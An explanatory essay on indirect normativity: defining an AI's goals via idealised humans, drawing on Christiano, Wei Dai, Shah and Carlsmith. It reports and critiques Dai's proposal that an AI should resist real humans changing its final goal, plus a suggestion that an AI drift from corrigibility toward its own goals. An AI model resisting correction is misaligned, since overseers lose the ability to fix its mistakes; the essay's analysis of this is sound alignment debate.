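The general approach, called indirect normativity, is to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (Effective Altruism Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano (2012) gave a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which relies on what a particular person would conclude with a computer to help them. He didn't think it was an adequate solution, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

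Christiano later separated two ideas in the proposal. The first was to define the person as the simplest model that fits a record of what they saw and how they responded. The second, which he thought was probably more important, was to work out what the person would do in a favourable environment. Yudkowsky's AI has to predict a wiser Fred, so someone has to define what counts as wiser. Under Christiano's second idea, the designer instead describes a good place to think, and Fred may or may not become wiser there. Dai's idealised humans are closer to this second idea.

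### The hybrid design

Simulating a whole community for centuries would take far too much computing power for an early AI. Dai's design, which he developed from a hint by Vladimir Nesov, tries to get around this:

1. The designers give the AI a final goal that refers to the reflective equilibrium of a group of idealised humans. This is the stable set of views they would reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.
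2. The AI can't yet calculate those views, so the designers give it the advice that it can serve the goal by learning from real humans. It might imitate them or infer their values from what they do.
3. Learning from real humans is therefore only a means to the final goal. If somebody corrupts those humans, the AI still has a reason to care about what the idealised ones would have concluded.
4. Once the AI is powerful enough, it can stop depending on real humans and work out what to do directly from the final goal.

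Suppose an AI helps run a city and at first learns from the residents, who like parks and hate cruelty. Years later, a rival's AI convinces them all that simulated minds can't suffer, and they ask for a cheap service that mistreats such minds. An AI that had only learned to please the residents would provide it, but Dai's AI might calculate that the residents would have objected after safe reflection.

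Shah's draft summary for his newsletter described the AI as switching to idealised humans when real people started contradicting each other a lot. Dai corrected this, because somebody might corrupt all the real people in the same direction, and they would then still agree. Dai wanted the AI to start inferring the idealised view as soon as it could.

The AI then has to decide which source to believe when the two conflict. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question real people are wrong with probability p, and the AI's calculation of the idealised view is wrong with probability q, independently. If they disagree, the chance that the people are the ones who are wrong is

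p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Suppose the people's error rate, p, is 5% and the error rate of the AI's calculation, q, is 40%. When the two disagree, the chance that the people are wrong is about 7%, so the AI should go along with them. If its calculation improves until q is 1%, that chance rises to about 84%, and the AI should trust the calculation. But nobody can measure either error rate on moral questions, because there is no list of correct answers. An AI that was overconfident about its calculation would mistake a sensible public for a corrupted one.

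There may also be a dangerous period when people's values are already corrupt and the AI's calculation is still poor. Dai claimed only that the AI would have a chance of becoming powerful enough to recover.

### An AI that resists its makers

Dai thought the AI should start protecting itself even before it could work out the idealised view, because real humans might become corrupt at any time without the AI being able to tell. In particular, it should resist any attempt by real humans to change its final goal.

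A serious drawback of this approach is that the AI may resist legitimate corrections to its goal. Suppose the designers forget to include children in the virtual community and realise a year later that people reason differently about the future when no children are around. When they try to correct the goal, the AI resists because it can't be sure whether they have found a mistake or somebody has corrupted them. Christiano's corrigible AI, by contrast, would help them fix the goal.

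*Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) takes the opposite approach for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. It proposes that developers make a model's only goal to empower particular people to understand, guide, modify and control it, instead of loading complex values into it beforehand. Developers could then correct a bad goal, but corrupted developers could use the same control to introduce one.

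Which approach is safer depends on whether designers are more likely to write the goal wrongly or to lose their good judgement later. For the first powerful AIs, a badly written goal seems the greater danger, because nobody has built a goal like Dai's into a powerful AI, and there is still little evidence that AI can corrupt people's values, as opposed to changing their opinions.

Christiano didn't think anyone had to choose between safety and corrigibility. He said an AI can be corrigible to anybody, and that Dai's concerns only suggest real-world humans may not be the best choice. The AI could be corrigible to idealised humans instead. When Dai asked whether iterated amplification could produce such an AI, Christiano said it could.

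Dai still had two doubts. Even idealised humans might not be perfectly safe, and programming philosophical reasoning directly might be safer. He also thought corrigibility seemed to conflict with transparency, and therefore with cooperation between AIs. He didn't explain why, but presumably an AI's promise is hard to trust if someone else can later alter the AI.

Christiano's answer makes the conflict milder in practice than it sounds, because idealised humans would know that the AI's model of them might be wrong, and so might well want it to stop when a real operator presses the off switch. But an AI that only predicts its idealised overseers loses much of the benefit of correction by real people, who can tell it things it didn't expect. The predicted overseers can object only to mistakes that the AI's own model is good enough to reveal. Running the full simulation would solve this, but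 early AIs can't do that, which is why the hybrid design exists.

A commenter suggested that an AI could gradually change from a corrigible system into one that pursues its own goals, as it learns well enough what those goals should be. The commenter expected no nasty surprises if the AI stayed mainly corrigible while learning. The suggestion fits the arithmetic above, in which the AI should rely on people until its own calculation becomes more reliable than they are, but it doesn't include a way to tell when that has happened.

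### Judging from a safe distance

Shah's first objection was that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised ones thinking about it from somewhere comfortable. His example, from Slate Star Codex, was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had said that waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique. Some people offered to waterboard him to see if he would change his mind, and he quickly did. In the blog's account, this was puzzling because Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but he apparently learned something from undergoing it that no description had taught him.

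Shah mentioned similar worries about paternalism in charity, where donors may make decisions for people whose lives they have never lived. He also argued that if judgement fails in unfamiliar situations, as Dai suggested, then idealised humans should be bad at judging the real world, since it is unfamiliar to them.

Christiano and Dai both answered that an idealised human who thinks an experience would improve their views can choose to have it. Hitchens's simulated counterpart, for example, could ask to be waterboarded after preparing for it, with friends nearby and the power to stop. Shah withdrew the objection. He had mistakenly assumed that the aim was to keep people away from experiences that might corrupt them, rather than to let them have those experiences only when they were ready.

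The reply works less well for experiences that change the person who is judging. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them regularly come to see this bliss as the highest good, because the machines affect the brain's reward system so strongly. The users say they have discovered how good life can be, but their friends think they are addicts. Hitchens also changed his mind because of an overwhelming experience, and most people would say that he learned something. It is hard to find a rule for accepting his change of mind while rejecting that of the machine users.

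Dai wasn't sure whether idealised humans should find out their values through experience or deliberation. He guessed that they should first deliberate about which to use, then do whatever they decided. This order is sensible because someone can still enter the machine after a century of thought, but may not want to come out once they are in. However, they would have to decide without knowing what the machine is like.

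### Simulated people with interests of their own

Christiano accepted that idealisation can distort the people it is meant to help. Vladimir Slepnev, for example, pointed out that an idealised human might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. If 1,000 simulated copies of you and the real you all wake up in identical bedrooms, you have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the real one. You might stop taking moral questions seriously, or start trying to please whoever is running the simulation.

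The designers could tell the simulated people the truth from the beginning, and Dai's openly virtual setting seems to allow this. But then they would know that a powerful AI is going to act on their conclusions. That would put them in nearly the same position as the person chosen by Zhu's button, facing all the temptations of power with little experience of it. A large group with different opinions would be safer than one person, as long as no faction could take over.

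Dai raised a separate problem about selfishness. If you are partly selfish and reflection doesn't change that, your idealised self, who is a simulated person, may care about themselves rather than you. When asked what the AI should do, they might ask to be kept running in a pleasant simulation forever, which would do nothing for you.

Shah noted that this partly revives the waterboarding objection. An idealised human may refuse a horrible experience because they would be the one to suffer it, even if their real counterpart needs the knowledge it would provide. Designers could ask the simulated humans only about their real counterparts' interests, but a selfish one may still answer carelessly.

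### Rough copies of people

The discussion so far has assumed that the simulated people are accurate copies. One commenter expected them to be inherently worse than real people. They might be slightly inaccurate predictions of human behaviour, or stay sane for only an hour after they start. Their advantages would be that they can work where real people can't, as in the unlimited tree of HCH, and that their surroundings protect them. Outside those surroundings, they would be as vulnerable as anyone else and might make worse decisions. The commenter therefore preferred to call them "models of humans".

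If each model stays sane for only an hour, 1,000 years of continuous reflection requires about 8.8 million handovers. This would bring back the difficulties of Ought's ten-minute relay. Each model would have more time than Ought's participants did, but a slow change of outlook is harder to write down than a computer program.

The commenter hoped that good environments would compensate for errors in rough models of people. The rough models might be able to build more accurate ones and put them in environments where they made better decisions, so that the early errors wouldn't affect the final result. That could work if the rough models can recognise a more accurate copy of a person, but a model with a slightly distorted sense of justice might reject the accurate copy as distorted.

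Christiano argued that small errors in a brain simulation should be easy to catch, because a slightly wrong simulation will soon make bad predictions, and people can rule it out by watching what the real person does. This is a good argument when the predictions are about behaviour that people can observe. It applies much less well to whether the simulation would hold the same views as the real person after centuries of thought, since the real person will never live that long.

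### Leaving the flaws to wiser people

Someone who knows about these dangers could warn the idealised humans and let them deal with the rest. In another forum discussion of this idea, a critic listed ways the process could fail, including social pressures becoming harmful and people becoming twisted in their ideal environment in ways that nobody can yet predict. The critic argued that we can't use the result of the process as the definition of human values, since we already know the process could go wrong.

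The reply was that the people inside can know about these failures too. They could keep part of their community in quarantine, study it from outside and look for signs of trouble. If they can anticipate a failure, and noticing it is enough to fix it, it shouldn't happen.

The critic described this as leaving every problem to "the wiser versions of ourselves". Those versions might never think of a danger the critic had thought of, or might think of it only after altering themselves. Including many different people would make such an oversight less likely, but it would also increase the risk of bad social dynamics.

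Another participant proposed a middle position, that people need to think enough in advance to give the idealised humans a core set of considerations from which to work out the rest. The critic agreed and said a theory of human values would supply some of that core.

Present-day people would still have to decide which problems to keep for themselves. The critic wanted them to work on values early and leave technical problems to their simulated successors, because we agree with our own values much more than with those that future simulated people might have. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, similarly saw no convincing reason why people couldn't delegate decision theory to an AI. This division seems right for questions with checkable answers. But part of the reason for idealising anyone was that present-day people aren't very good at working out what they value, and leaving that work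 to them undermines it.

### When idealisations disagree

Even with perfect simulations full of unselfish people, a designer has to choose which simulation to use. Carlsmith once tended to believe that what is valuable for you is whatever a suitably idealised version of you would value. In his essay, he explains why he came to doubt that this gives anyone an authoritative standard.

He compares people with a robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a slot inside it. An engineer can make the robot cleverer and then check that the slot hasn't changed. People have no such slot, so idealisation has to derive a definite set of values from their tangled desires, habits and beliefs. Nobody can check whether it preserved the person's true values, because on this view those are whatever values idealisation produces.

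Hitting someone on the head until they want to eat bricks clearly doesn't count as idealising them, but other procedures are much harder to judge. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist may think the novel would brainwash them, but after reading it they will think it helped them see the truth. So whether their idealised self is an egoist or an altruist depends on whether the procedure's designer makes the novel available.

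A designer could try to avoid such choices by giving the idealised person all relevant information. Carlsmith thinks this person would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls his own version "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, and can only explain this to ordinary Joe by saying that it's a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien. A second galaxy Joe, who had learned the same facts in a different order, might want something else.

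People could also choose the reflection procedure according to their current views, but they can be as confused about how to reflect as about what to want. Choosing this way would also put their current opinions about reflection beyond criticism. Someone might choose a procedure that protects their religion from all new evidence, and they would never find out if that was a mistake.

The last possibility Carlsmith considers is the idealisation procedure your idealised self would choose. This is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Requiring that people approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because people who had been successfully brainwashed would also approve.

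He also finds no natural place to stop. If someone proposes ten copies of him thinking for 1,000 years, he wonders why it shouldn't be 100 copies or a billion years. Dai's virtual community would need similar decisions about who lives there and how long they think before their answer counts.

This would matter less if different procedures led to the same values. Shah thought that thousands of years of effort had produced little consensus about what is good. In a discussion of whether AI could do better, Dai answered that the thinking done in those years is a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could perform. That is a reason not to give up on agreement, but it isn't much evidence that more thinking would produce it.

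Idealised humans may agree more easily on what to reject than on what to do. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so doing that would probably be a mistake for him whichever idealisation procedure is right. If a designer tried 100 reasonable idealisations, 97 might reject a particular plan even though the group split 40, 35 and 25 over what to do instead. An AI could then treat the group's strong objections as warnings without choosing among the alternatives, much as Yudkowsky wanted his AI to heed warnings more readily than positive instructions. This seems the most defensible use of idealised humans, though a veto doesn't help when doing nothing would also be a serious mistake.

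Some people might argue that you should defer to idealisation anyway. If the procedures give the same answer, you gain by following them, and if they don't, all outcomes are equally good, so you lose nothing. Lukas, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, replied that this works only for people whose values are still unsettled, because someone with firm convictions can lose something they care about by following a partly arbitrary procedure.

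Carlsmith concludes that his idealised selves are candidate advisers and that he must choose how far to trust them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that created it. Under Dai's design, the friend could reject that self in his own life, but the AI would resist if he tried to remove it from the AI's final goal.
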